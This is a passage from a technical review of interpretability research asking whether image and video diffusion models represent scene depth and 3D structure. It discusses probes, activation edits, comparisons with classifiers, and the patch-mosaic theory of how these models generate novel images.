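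For depth, the median RMSE fell from 1.02 to 0.63. It could hardly have fallen to zero, because a shifted depth map with smeared edges may not correspond to any natural scene. The probe also had an error of about 0.5 even at step 5, so edits made through it can specify depth only roughly.

In a further experiment, the researchers copied the main object's depth values to a second place in the depth map, so that the map contained two objects at the same distance. They then pushed the copy back in stages and edited the activations to match each version. A second object appeared at the corresponding place in the picture, and it seemed farther away as they pushed the copy back. In some pictures it became blurred, and in one it also became smaller.

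The shrinking proves little, because the researchers had already scaled down the copy in the depth map to respect perspective. The blur is more interesting because a depth map contains none. If the edit did act through depth, the network added the blur that distant objects usually have behind a sharp subject. But a strong edit could also blur an object just by disturbing its activations. The experiment required hand-made depth maps, and the researchers did not score it across the dataset, so the results are only suggestive examples.

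### Did the edits act through depth?

The interventions leave little doubt that the network uses some internal representation of where the main object goes. With the prompt and starting noise unchanged, the object tended to move to where the edit specified. It is less clear that the network was using depth.

A sideways shift moves an object's outline without changing its distance. A network that represented only which areas are object and which are background could respond to many of the shifted depth maps by moving the object, which would also improve the depth score. A better test would change depth while keeping outlines fixed, for example by lengthening the street behind a car or bringing a distant wall closer. The inserted object comes closest, but its outline and depth changed together.

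Another problem is that MiDaS, which produced the labels, also judged the edited pictures and may have counted a blurred object as a distant one. The researchers had also discarded the corrupted images, so their edits did not test whether an internal layout still controls the picture when the generator is producing a corrupted scene.

The space in which the researchers made their edits is also large. A 64-by-64 layer with 320 activations per position has about 1.3 million activations, and all sixteen layers together have about 11.6 million. The depth probe reads only one number at each position, so many different edits would produce the same reading but could have different effects on the picture.

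This is a practical worry because Chen and colleagues made their edits with Adam, a standard optimisation method that rescales the gradient separately for each number. With a linear probe, Adam changes every activation at a position by about the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its weight. In the toy example from earlier, the weights were 2 and −1, and the activations at the car's bonnet were (2, 1), which gave a distance of 3. To raise the distance to 8, following the gradient itself leads to (4, 0), while equal-sized changes lead to about (3.67, −0.67), which also gives 8. If a real probe's weights followed a bell curve, more than a third of such an edit, measured by squared length, would lie outside the direction that the probe measures, and later layers might respond to that part.

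Even an edit that changes the depth probe's output exactly as intended could change other features, because the probe may rely on anything correlated with depth, such as texture or height in the frame. The control is an edit of the same size, in the same layers and at the same positions and steps, but along a direction that doesn't affect the depth probe's output. If that edit also moved the object to the new place, the effect would not be specific to depth. A stricter control would change the depth probe's output while keeping the object probe's output fixed, so that a moved outline could not explain the result.

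Chen and colleagues ran neither control. Their only baseline for the edits was the unedited picture. An arbitrary disturbance seems unlikely to place an object as accurately as their edits did, so the first control would probably support their findings. The result of the second is harder to predict, and it matters more for the claim about depth.

Other editing methods can reduce the optimiser's freedom. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many possible components, with only a few active at once. The experimenter chooses the components associated with an object in advance, then strengthens them in one quadrant of the picture and suppresses them everywhere else, so no optimiser can reach the goal through whichever activations are convenient. But even complete success at this task would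 show control only over layout, meaning where in the frame an object appears, and not over depth.

Wang, Morano and colleagues (2026) describe the opposite risk in *Linear Probes Can Guide*. They steered a generator that produces the features of a pretrained vision network, which a decoder then turns into a picture. Pushing those features only along a probe's direction could produce the desired probe reading without the matching change in the picture, a failure they call "probe hacking". The edits to Stable Diffusion can't have been probe hacking alone, because TRACER and MiDaS detected the changes in the finished pictures. Several of the methods that Wang and colleagues test spread a correction to features that vary together with the probed one. This improves control but makes a successful edit harder to interpret, because the features that move along with depth may cause much of the change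 in the picture.

### Depth in diffusion transformers

Two studies from 2026 show that depth is also recoverable from diffusion transformers, though neither repeats the experiments on Stable Diffusion v1.

In *MMDiff*, Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht (2026) left the generator FLUX.1-dev unchanged and trained decoders on its activations. One test used NYU Depth v2, a collection of indoor photographs with depth measured by a sensor rather than estimated by another network. They added noise to the photographs, ran them through FLUX and read activations from four layers. The depth predictions had an RMSE of 0.370 with activations from four noise levels, and 0.700 with only the almost noise-free level. These errors are on a different scale from those for Stable Diffusion v1. They conclude that information about the scene is spread over the denoising process, with coarse layout at the early steps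 and fine detail at the later ones.

Using real measurements removes one objection to the earlier work, but the decoders create another. Together they have about 36 million adjustable parameters, whereas the depth probe for Stable Diffusion had at most 1,280 weights. They also receive maps showing how strongly each part of the picture matches the words "near" and "far". Decoders this large can do much of the depth estimation themselves, so the result shows that FLUX's activations contain enough information to estimate depth, but not that FLUX has already computed it.

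In the other study, *ReaDiT Guidance* (2026), Mahajan, Liu and colleagues go on to steer the images that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and FLUX.1-dev generate. They build on *Readout Guidance* (2023), which attached small networks to the activations of a U-Net and used their readings of depth or pose to guide generation. They found that activations differ a lot from layer to layer in U-Nets but are very similar across blocks in diffusion transformers, where a single block was generally enough to predict depth. They trained the readout on about 16,000 photographs, with depth labels from the estimator Depth Anything V2.

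During generation, the program compares the readout's depth map with a target map and uses the gradient to adjust the latent, several times per step. On Stable Diffusion 3, with targets from other generated pictures, the new method had an RMSE of 0.249, compared with 0.370 for the older method adapted to the same model and 0.262 for ControlNet, which trains a large additional network to feed the depth map into the generator. With targets from real photographs, ControlNet did better, with an RMSE of 0.302 compared with 0.337 for the new method.

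Mahajan and colleagues' method controls pictures fairly well, but it is a weaker causal test than the edits to Stable Diffusion v1. It changes the latent, which is the network's input, so everything computed from it changes too. The adjustment could write an object's outline straight into the latent, and the network would then complete the picture without using its own representation of depth. The readout is also non-linear and has about 53 million parameters. The main comparison includes only guided methods, so it doesn't show how much closer guidance brought the pictures to the target.

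On FLUX, the same steering method had an RMSE of 0.273, compared with 0.097 for OminiControl, which gives the transformer the depth map as an additional input. FLUX can therefore follow a layout much more closely when it receives depth directly than when it is steered this way. The gap may reflect the steering method more than FLUX's internal representation.

As of late 2026, no published study appears to have combined linear depth probes, an untrained network for comparison, and activation edits with matched controls on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3. *DreamReader* (2026), a toolkit for experiments of this kind, describes causal work on text-to-image models as fragmented and mostly limited to isolated probing techniques. Some causal studies address narrower questions. In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, for example, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) traced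 how words for spatial relations influence the image in small models they trained themselves.

Work on video generators has gone somewhat further than probing for a depth map. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (2025) uses a probe that takes four frames of a video and predicts the camera's movement and the position of each visible point in a coordinate system shared by all four frames. That target is closer to a model of a scene than to a model of one view.

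*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) describes an attempt to make a ball roll to the right by changing activations, with a prompt that named no direction. The researchers compared each steered clip with a useful baseline, an unsteered clip from the same starting noise, so a ball that was already going to roll right didn't count as a success. Averaging the steering signal over all positions kept only about 3% of it, probably because the moving ball occupies just a few positions. This is a reason to match any control edit to the original edit position by position, as well as in overall size.

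*DiffusionBrowser* (2025) reports the experiment most similar to the depth edits in Stable Diffusion. It steers a small video generator by using gradients to change its activations until a decoded depth map, or a map of which way surfaces face, moves towards a target. The failures occurred when the requested changes were drastic, such as removing half of the depth map or turning surfaces to face in physically implausible directions. The researchers offer several possible reasons, including that the generator understands three-dimensional space too poorly, that the decoder is too limited, and that the steering method is too crude. Their experiment can't separate these, so it is unclear whether the generator lacked a usable representation of such scenes or had one that the edit failed to reach.

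## Can depth be read from any good image representation?

Networks that don't generate images also carry depth information in their activations, including some trained only to label photographs and others trained on unlabelled images. If a probe can read depth from these networks as well as it can from Stable Diffusion, its success shows only that a network's representation of an image is detailed enough to compute depth from. It doesn't show anything specific to a generator's model of scenes.

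One can accept Chen and colleagues' measurements and still object that decodable depth doesn't show the generator has a model of the scene, since by the same reasoning a photograph classifier would have one too. The strength of this objection depends on how accurately depth can be decoded from other networks, and on how much of the depth computation the probe does itself.

### What a probe's accuracy measures

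In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to detect when a probe on a language network learns the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. Their probes assigned each word one of 45 grammatical categories, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random category, so "car" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

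A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. A linear probe was about as accurate on the real task (97.2%) but scored 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0, so its accuracy is much better evidence about the network. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the network's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the word's identity is easier to read from the first layer.

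An equivalent control for depth might assign a random distance to each kind of object, so that every chair is at 3 and every lamp at 8. If a probe learned these distances as easily as real depth, it could be recognising objects and looking up their usual distances. Chen and colleagues used a different control, in which the probe still had to predict real depth but from a randomised network instead of a trained one.

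*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to control tasks because the best model for such a task is a pure memoriser, which makes the task unlike natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the network has nothing to contribute when labels are random. Its method, which reads a language model through prompts, scored 74.48% on a control task. This suggested that the method was unselective, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

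Even a perfectly selective probe would not answer the objection, because a probe on a classifier might be just as selective. Yonatan Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) is the usual reference on the limits of probing. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) cites it for the point that linear probes measure what a fixed readout can decode, "not what a model uses or contains".

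### Seven questions about pairs of regions

Zhan, Zheng and colleagues made the broadest comparison on real photographs in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (NeurIPS 2024). For each property of a scene, they chose a suitably annotated collection of photographs, trained a linear classifier on each layer of a network, and kept the layer that did best on validation images. They then scored that layer and its classifier on separate test photographs. For Stable Diffusion, they also searched over noise levels, adding noise to the photograph's latent and running the network with an empty prompt.

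The classifier answers a yes-or-no question about two marked regions, A and B. Its input is the difference between the regions' average activations, v_A − v_B, or the absolute value of that difference when the order of the regions doesn't matter. For depth, the calculation amounts to giving each region a distance score and comparing the two:

w · (v_A − v_B) = w · v_A − w · v_B

In the earlier toy example, the shopfront's activations were (5, 2), the bonnet's were (2, 1), and the weights were 2 and −1. The difference is (3, 1), and its weighted sum is 2×3 − 1×1 = 5, so the shopfront is farther away.

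The scores below are areas under the ROC curve. A score of 90 means a randomly chosen "yes" pair outranks a randomly chosen "no" pair 90% of the time, and random guessing would score 50. DINOv1 and DINOv2 learn from unlabelled pictures, OpenCLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and VQGAN is an image generator that builds a picture piece by piece.

| Question about regions A and B | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | OpenCLIP | DINOv1 | VQGAN |
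|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same plane? | 96.3 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 91.4 | 81.3 |
| On perpendicular planes? | 86.0 | 82.1 | 71.8 | 71.3 | 62.0 |
| Same material? | 83.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 65.5 |
| Is A supported by B? | 92.1 | 92.8 | 90.6 | 90.8 | 84.1 |
| An object and its shadow? | 95.4 | 95.8 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 89.0 |
| Parts of one object, separated by occlusion? | 84.8 | 84.4 | 81.2 | 79.9 | 78.4 |
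| Is A farther away than B? | 99.6 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 97.1 | 91.8 |

These results largely support the objection, because they show that learning to generate images is neither necessary nor sufficient for readable scene structure. DINOv2 does not generate images, yet it scores within a point of Stable Diffusion on five of the seven questions. VQGAN does generate images but scores lowest on all seven, below even DINOv1, which learned from the same photographs.

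Stable Diffusion has a clear lead on perpendicular planes, by 3.9 points over DINOv2 and 14.2 over OpenCLIP. It may really be better at representing how surfaces are oriented. But it also had more chances to score well, because the search covered about 50 noise levels for each of eight layers, while for the other networks it covered only layers.

The depth question is too easy to distinguish between the best networks. Position in the frame often reveals the answer, and even VQGAN scores 91.8. The comparison includes a random classifier but not one that uses only the regions' positions in the frame. The questions about material and occlusion are harder, and Zhan and colleagues say the lower scores could mean either that the networks model these properties poorly or that a linear probe can't extract them.

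### Depth in metres, and the same object from another side

In *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*, El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) used a harder test, which was to predict the distance of every pixel. They also raised the objection explicitly, noting that other researchers had emphasised depth in generative models but that classifiers and self-supervised networks did comparably well.

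El Banani and colleagues used a small convolutional network as their probe and combined activations from several layers, because they saw no reason why a network should store depth linearly or in a single place. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) defends linear probes in studies of physics, on the grounds that a more flexible probe may approximate the physics on its own. Similarly, El Banani and colleagues' probe, like the large decoders on FLUX, may work out some of the depth itself instead of reading it from the activations.

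They also tested whether a network represents a point the same way from different viewpoints. Without training a probe, they took two photographs of an object, such as a toy dinosaur, and matched each patch in one with the patch in the other that had the most similar activations. They counted how many of the 1,000 most distinctive matches paired patches showing nearly the same physical point.

The table gives the depth error for indoor photographs and the share of correct matches for photographs of objects. Each network's matching scores come from the layer with the highest average score over all viewing angles.

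| Network | Training task | Depth error (m) | Correct matches, views 0–30° apart | Correct matches, views 90–120° apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 0.33 | 90.6% | 32.0% |
| DeiT III | Classification | 0.42 | 91.5% | 22.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Generation | 0.48 | 91.2% | 11.1% |
| CLIP, ConvNeXt version | Matching captions | 0.48 | 84.5% | 18.1% |
| MiDaS | Depth estimation | 0.53 | 82.2% | 22.9% |
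| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | 0.66 | 76.9% | 11.1% |
| CLIP, transformer version | Matching captions | 0.95 | 42.3% | 10.7% |

DeiT III was trained only to label what is in a photograph, yet a probe reads depth from it more accurately than from Stable Diffusion. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on decodability alone as evidence of a world model.

MiDaS is a depth estimator, yet a new probe on its activations did worse than one on the classifier's. It would be odd to conclude from this that the classifier represents depth better. A probe's error depends on how well the arrangement of the activations suits that probe and that collection of photographs, as well as on how much the activations contain about depth. The networks also differ in size and training data, as El Banani and colleagues point out, so the ranking needs to be interpreted with care.

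The matching results are worse for Stable Diffusion. It is among the best models when the viewpoint barely changes, but it falls to about the level of the transformer version of CLIP when the viewpoint changes by 90 to 120 degrees. Its score drops similarly in rooms, from 66.4% for views less than 15 degrees apart to 8.4% for views more than 60 degrees apart, although it stays among the best there up to 60 degrees.

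When the model compares views of a chair from different sides, it tends to match a leg with the wrong leg. El Banani and colleagues suggest that the activations combine the type of part with its place in the picture, as in "the chair leg on the right". When the camera moves round to the back, a different leg is on the right. They suspect a link to the extra faces that appear on some animals when image generators are used to build three-dimensional models, since two faces can share an ear.

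These failures limit what Stable Diffusion's scene representation could contain, but they aren't evidence against a depth map, which describes only one viewpoint. The test could also miss information about an object's shape, because it measures the overall similarity of two sets of activations, and other features could outweigh shape in that measure. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* argues that neither depth nor consistency between views is necessarily the best way to compare different families of models.

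### Does CLIP break the rule?

Not all good image representations make depth readable. The transformer version of CLIP recognises objects well and is a standard component of other systems, but its depth error is almost twice Stable Diffusion's. According to El Banani and colleagues, it seems to have captured only rough patterns, such as that the floor is close.

CLIP's depth error falls from 0.95 to 0.48 metres, the same as Stable Diffusion's, when it uses a convolutional architecture called ConvNeXt and more varied training images. Matching pictures with captions therefore doesn't prevent a network from learning depth. Even a transformer version of CLIP scored 99.2 on depth order in Zhan and colleagues' test, though it was much larger and only had to pick which of two marked regions was farther away. A network could do that from rough expectations about depth and still be unable to recover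 the depth of something as thin as a chair leg.

Rankings also change with the property tested. *ImageNet3D* (2024) used linear probes to predict which way objects were facing. DINOv2 came first, and MAE, whose depth error is high in the table above, came second. The gaps between networks were much smaller than in El Banani and colleagues' results.

The objection requires only that depth be readable from some networks that don't generate pictures, and DINOv2 and DeiT III are enough. CLIP's weakness at depth rules out the stronger claim that depth can be read from every useful image representation. Something about the training data, the task or the architecture makes depth readable, but El Banani and colleagues could not isolate which.

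### Asking a generator to draw the depth map

A researcher can avoid probes by giving a generator a photograph and asking for its depth map. Di and Wang, in *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?*, built a benchmark called ProbeGen on this idea. For depth, they prompted the generator for a greyscale picture in which brighter means closer. For counting, they prompted it to put a small red dot on every object of a given kind, and a program counted the dots. Each test used 100 photographs.

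A drawn map has no units, so Di and Wang multiplied its grey values by one number and added another, choosing the two numbers that best fit the measured depths. The depth errors below are averages, given as percentages of the true distance. The counting error is the average difference between the program's count and the true number of objects.

| System | Depth error, NYUv2 (indoor) | Depth error, DIODE | Depth error, KITTI (roads) | Counting error |
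|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 (depth specialist) | 4.7 | 11.0 | 9.1 | – |
| Lotus-2 (generator adapted for depth) | 4.7 | 7.0 | 8.9 | – |
| Qwen-Edit-2511 | 6.1 | 9.0 | 11.0 | invalid |
| GPT-Image-2 | 9.6 | 32.8 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 11.0 | 35.8 | 17.0 | 4.7 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 11.1 | 31.4 | 17.4 | 3.9 |
| FLUX.2-dev | invalid | invalid | invalid | invalid |
| CountGD++ (counting specialist) | – | – | – | 9.8 |
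| Gemini 3.5 Flash (answers with a number) | – | – | – | 1.6 |

Specialist models are clearly better on depth. On counting, Nano Banana 2 does much better than the specialist, CountGD++, probably because the benchmark includes many unusual kinds of object that don't suit CountGD++. Models that simply answer with a number do better still.

The best general generators evidently produce something related to depth. It is harder to say how good the maps are, because the fitting step can multiply all the grey values by zero, turning even a useless drawing into a map with the same depth everywhere. Di and Wang don't report the error of such a flat map, which would help in interpreting the errors above 30% on DIODE.

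Qwen-Edit's low errors are weak evidence of emergence because its training included examples of depth estimation, according to its developers' technical report. Di and Wang therefore treat it as close to a supervised system. The makers of the proprietary generators haven't disclosed whether their training also included such examples. A probe on Stable Diffusion v1 avoids this problem because that model was trained without depth labels.

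No generator reliably drew a map of surface normals, the directions that surfaces face. The results had the right sort of colours but didn't follow the prescribed colour code or preserve the geometry. El Banani and colleagues' probe, however, recovered surface directions from Stable Diffusion with an error of 24.7 degrees, close to DINOv2's 22.4. These are different generators, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a failed drawing doesn't show that the information is missing. In many of the failures Di and Wang describe, the generator didn't follow instructions or keep its output aligned with the photograph. Some versions of GPT-Image, for example, redrew the scene and put new designs on the bottle caps they were supposed to mark.

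Valentin Gabeur and colleagues made Vision Banana by further training Nano Banana Pro to follow instructions for visual tasks (*Image Generators Are Generalist Vision Learners*, 2026). Di and Wang quote its depth errors as 8.1 on NYUv2, 10.8 on DIODE and 10.7 on KITTI. They warn that these figures can't be compared directly with their own, because Vision Banana was evaluated on full benchmarks and with different prompts.

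A generator that becomes a good depth estimator after light additional training probably had much of what it needed already. But that training teaches the task as well as the output format. El Banani and colleagues left the networks' weights unchanged because success after further training may mean only that the old weights were a good starting point. The same objection would apply to a classifier trained further on depth.

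### Physics in video generators

In one test on video, generators do better than other networks. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, tested whether linear probes could tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. To see how a generator responds to a real video, they ran its sampling process backwards, from the clean latent to noise, and recorded the activations along the way.

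The probes averaged 81.27% on the generator WAN, compared with 71.36% on V-JEPA 2, a network trained to predict hidden parts of videos. Probes scored higher on all three generators than on any of the comparison networks. Probes on the compressed latents did no better than chance, which suggests the generators computed the distinction themselves. In simple simulated videos, linear probes also recovered a ball's starting position almost perfectly and its starting speed nearly as well.

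The probes used activations averaged over all positions. A latent averaged this way would keep very little information about where anything was, so the latent's failure is weaker evidence than it seems. The probe might also be detecting that a video was unlike the training videos, since impossible events are improbable. On a newer set of realistic scenes with moving cameras, every network scored between about 55% and 68%, and the generators had no overall advantage.

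The evidence that generators use the information probes can read is mixed. Esmati and colleagues added noise to one block of layers at a time during generation and measured how far the probes' plausibility scores for the resulting video fell. In WAN, noise did the most damage in roughly the first nine of its thirty blocks, but plausibility was most readable around block 22. The researchers suggest that the network establishes physical structure early and makes it easy to read later. But noise in an early block disrupts everything computed after it, so this experiment can't show that the damage was specific to physics.

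Another of their results weakens the causal interpretation. When they ran the sampling process backwards in 20 steps instead of 100, the recovered noise still reproduced the original video with a mild loss of quality, but the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. They conclude that the physical information belongs to the exact path between noise and video. The result could also mean that the network can reproduce a video without the signal the probe detects.

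*PhysWeep* (2026) describes a further gap between what probes can read and what generators do. It put a physical quantity in the prompt and measured the motion in the generated video. None of three open generators detectably followed the request, and two produced a few fixed, wrong values that depended on the starting noise. The video network could still have a usable representation of motion, since the fault may lie in how the text reaches it.

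### Use, timing and shared models

Comparisons with classifiers weaken the evidence from probes but not the evidence from interventions. When Chen and colleagues edited activations in Stable Diffusion, objects moved in the finished picture. With DINOv2 and DeiT III, researchers have shown only that depth can be read from the representations. The interventions are the best reply to the objection, although they are stronger evidence for layout than for depth.

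Researchers could run a similar test on a classifier. If changing its internal representation of depth made it relabel a car as a toy car, the classifier would be using depth too. Both networks would then have a causal representation of depth, and finding one in the classifier would hardly be a reason to deny that the image generator has one.

Another reply is that Chen and colleagues found layout in Stable Diffusion's activations when the picture was still mostly noise, and a network that only reads pictures has no comparable stage. Zhan and colleagues, by contrast, got their best depth result at noise level 60 out of 1,000, and El Banani and colleagues used almost no noise, so both studies measured how well Stable Diffusion reads an existing photograph.

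This reply is incomplete, because the generator's early guess at the finished picture may already show the layout. A fair comparison would be to decode that guess, give it to DINOv2 and train a new probe on DINOv2's features. If the new probe did as well as one trained on Stable Diffusion's own activations, early depth would be no more specific to the generator than late depth. Some studies of video generators compare probes with the generator's guess, but *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* notes that they read the guess with an off-the-shelf evaluator or score it by its true quality. An off-the-shelf evaluator may do badly on blurry guesses, as MiDaS did on partly denoised pictures.

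One could also accept that depth is widely decodable and conclude that several kinds of network have models of scenes. Information about which surfaces are near could help a network name an object, match two views of it or draw it. Li and colleagues' definition applies to each network separately, so more than one kind can have a world model. On this view, the objection is right that depth isn't special to generators, but that doesn't show that generators have no model of it.

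The matching results suggest that if these networks model scenes, they do so mainly from one viewpoint at a time. El Banani and colleagues offer two explanations. The networks may hold a set of view-specific descriptions, as some theories of human shape perception propose, or they may simply be good image models with features that happen to be enough to estimate the depth of visible surfaces. The first explanation requires a link between the separate views of an object, and neither a depth probe nor a depth map drawn on request can show whether that link exists.

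## Could images be assembled from local patches without a scene model?

A generator might draw pictures without a model of the scene even if depth can be read from its activations. To support this possibility, someone has to show how a network could produce new and mostly plausible pictures from surface statistics alone. Kamb and Ganguli (2025) did this for small networks in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, first posted in December 2024. In their theory, a generated picture is a patch mosaic, an image assembled from small pieces of training images that fit their neighbours but follow no global plan. Given the training images and the starting noise, the theory predicts which picture a particular network will draw.

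### Why a perfect denoiser would only copy

Suppose a network trains on a thousand pictures. At first, the best estimate of the clean picture is a blurry average of all thousand, each weighted by the probability that it was the source of the noisy picture. Each denoising step moves the picture a little towards the training pictures with the highest weights. This raises their weights, so they count for even more in the next estimate. The process ends on exactly one training picture.

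A network with the best possible training score would therefore only reproduce its training images. Real generators sometimes do this, but they mostly produce new images, so they must miss the optimum in some useful way. Kamb and Ganguli investigated whether two constraints on convolutional networks, equivariance and locality, explain this.

Equivariance means that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. A convolution has this property because it applies the same weights at every position. The best denoiser constrained only by equivariance treats every shifted copy of a training picture as another training picture. It could therefore generate only training pictures and shifted copies of them, such as a photograph of a dog moved to the left.

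Locality means that the estimate for a pixel depends only on a window around it. Distant pixels are therefore matched to training pictures independently, so one corner of a new picture can come to resemble one training photograph and the opposite corner another. With locality alone, each patch must still appear in the same position it had in its training picture. If the model also applies the same rule at every position (translation equivariance), a patch from anywhere in a training picture can appear anywhere in the new one.

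### The estimate for a single pixel

Kamb and Ganguli derived the best denoiser that obeys both constraints. It is a formula that needs the training pictures but no training. Rearranged to give the clean value of one pixel, it reads

estimated clean pixel = Σᵢ wᵢ × (centre pixel of training patch i)

wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / 2(1 − a)) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ² / 2(1 − a))

As before, *a* is the noise setting, and dᵢ is the distance between the noisy patch around the pixel and √a times training patch i. The sum runs over patches from every position in every training picture. Patches that resemble the noisy one get more weight, and the weights add up to one.

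For example, suppose the training images show light trousers on a dark background, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and the window is three pixels in a row. Suppose also that the only patches are background, cloth, and the narrow gap between two legs. At *a* = 0.25, √a is 0.5 and 2(1 − a) is 1.5. The noisy pixels are (0.6, 0.3, 0.5).

| Training patch | Patch × 0.5 | Squared distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
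| Background (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Cloth (1, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| Gap (1, 0, 1) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.10 | 0.37 |

The estimate for the middle pixel is 0.25 × 0 + 0.38 × 1 + 0.37 × 0 = 0.38, which is grey. Some steps later, *a* might have risen to 0.81 and the pixels might be (0.9, 0.2, 0.8). The same calculation then gives weights of 0.02, 0.23 and 0.75, and the estimate falls to 0.23. As the noise disappears, almost all the weight goes to the gap patch and the pixel turns black.

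Kamb and Ganguli prove that once this process settles, every pixel matches the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings. In their simplest example, the training set is one all-black picture and one all-white picture. A denoiser without constraints could produce only those two. With three-by-three windows, the formula can produce any picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window. This includes stripes two pixels thick, where each pixel's window contains six pixels of its colour, but not a line one pixel thick, where the window of a pixel on the line contains only three. The number of possible pictures grows exponentially with the size of the grid, and no part of the calculation describes any of them as a whole.

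### How well the theory fits

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to the formula and to trained convolutional networks and compared the finished pictures. They used four collections of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothes (FashionMNIST), colour photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10), and faces (CelebA). They measured the match with r², which shows how closely the pixel values of two pictures track each other and equals 1 for a perfect match. Their summary reports a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best network on each collection. Their detailed results give lower medians for some combinations of network and collection, down to 0.89. Even with the lower medians, the formula predicts individual pictures, including ones very unlike any training picture.

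The formula takes only the window size at each noise level from the trained networks. Kamb and Ganguli found that the window starts large and shrinks to less than about five pixels near the end. The large early windows make the theory less extreme than the word "mosaic" suggests. One of their two architectures, a ResNet, can have a window of at most 17 by 17 pixels, but that is just over half the width of a 32-pixel picture. Much of an object's coarse shape can come from a single large patch.

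Position within the frame also helps a network arrange patches. Convolutional networks usually surround a picture with zeros, which provides some information about where pixels near an edge are. When Kamb and Ganguli removed this cue by joining opposite edges, a network trained on digits produced pictures more like textures and less like digits. For faces, the version of the formula that best matched their U-Net had no equivariance, so a patch could only come from the same position in a training picture. Eyes and mouths appear in similar places throughout CelebA, so a network can arrange a face by position alone, without relating one eye to the other.

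The theory also reproduces the networks' mistakes. The networks trained on clothes drew trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes, and the formula drew matching errors from the same noise. If the noise favours the gap patch at two places across the cloth, both gaps deepen and the trousers end up with three legs. Each gap fits its neighbours, and because the window is under five pixels wide, the estimate for a pixel in one gap doesn't depend on whether there is another gap farther along.

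This explanation fits errors in which every small region is right but the whole is wrong. It doesn't necessarily explain a six-fingered hand from a large model, because self-attention lets such a model compare each finger with all the others. That error would need another explanation, unless there were evidence that the model wasn't using attention in that way.

### What does attention add?

Kamb and Ganguli also compared their unmodified formula with a published U-Net with self-attention layers, trained on CIFAR10. Over 100 pictures, the median r² was about 0.77. A denoiser that only copies training pictures scored about 0.48 on the same noise, so the local formula's score was a little more than halfway from the copying score to a perfect match.

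Some of the network's pictures were as incoherent as the mosaics and closely resembled them. Others showed a coherent object with little visible resemblance to the mosaic. The largest group fell between these, with a coherent object that seemed to have been carved out of the mosaic, often against a smoother background.

The shortfall suggests that attention adds long-range order, but this order need not come from a scene model. The network could be representing an object in front of a background, or it could be using surface statistics of flat pictures that span long distances. For example, a dog's coat has matching colours at both ends, and a sharp region in the middle of a picture usually has a blurred one around it.

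As a first step towards a theory of this, Finn, Keller and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to a convolutional network with a single self-attention layer at the end in *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models*. Their theory suggests that attention will arrange local features consistently across the whole image, and they observed this on a dataset they made to test it. This kind of consistency doesn't require representing depth, occlusion or light sources.

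### Beyond small pictures

The direct evidence for the mosaic theory comes from networks that take no text prompt, work on pixels instead of latents, and produce images no more than 32 pixels across. Kamb and Ganguli chose simple datasets because their theory covers only convolutional networks, and more complex datasets need attention and latent spaces. The theory makes no direct prediction about Stable Diffusion or FLUX.

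Other researchers question its account of where locality comes from. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that networks learn to rely on nearby pixels because of correlations in the images, not because convolutions force them to. *Localized Diffusion Models* (2025) notes in support that this team found locality across different architectures. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) adds that the training procedure may also keep networks from memorising, since it selects one function from all those the architecture allows.

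If Lukoianov and colleagues are right, locality matters for large generators too, because a transformer trained on photographs should also learn it. But the transformer could still use distant pixels when they are informative, whereas a small convolutional window always excludes them. Local behaviour in a large generator would therefore not rule out a scene model at the stages where the network draws on more distant pixels.

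Bradley (2025) extended the idea to prompts in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*. Here, the estimate for a pixel depends on only a few other pixels and a few of the conditions in the prompt, ideally the ones relevant to that part of the picture. Bradley trained models on computer-drawn scenes with one to three objects, told them where to put the objects, and tested whether they could draw more than three. The table gives the largest number of objects each model could draw at least occasionally, provided it could also do so for every smaller number.

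| How the model receives the locations | Largest number of objects |
|---|---|
| Grid marking every object | 7 |
| Grid marking one object chosen at random | 2 |
| List of every object's coordinates | 3 |
| Grid marking one object, with locality built in | 9 |
| List of coordinates, with locality built in | 9 |

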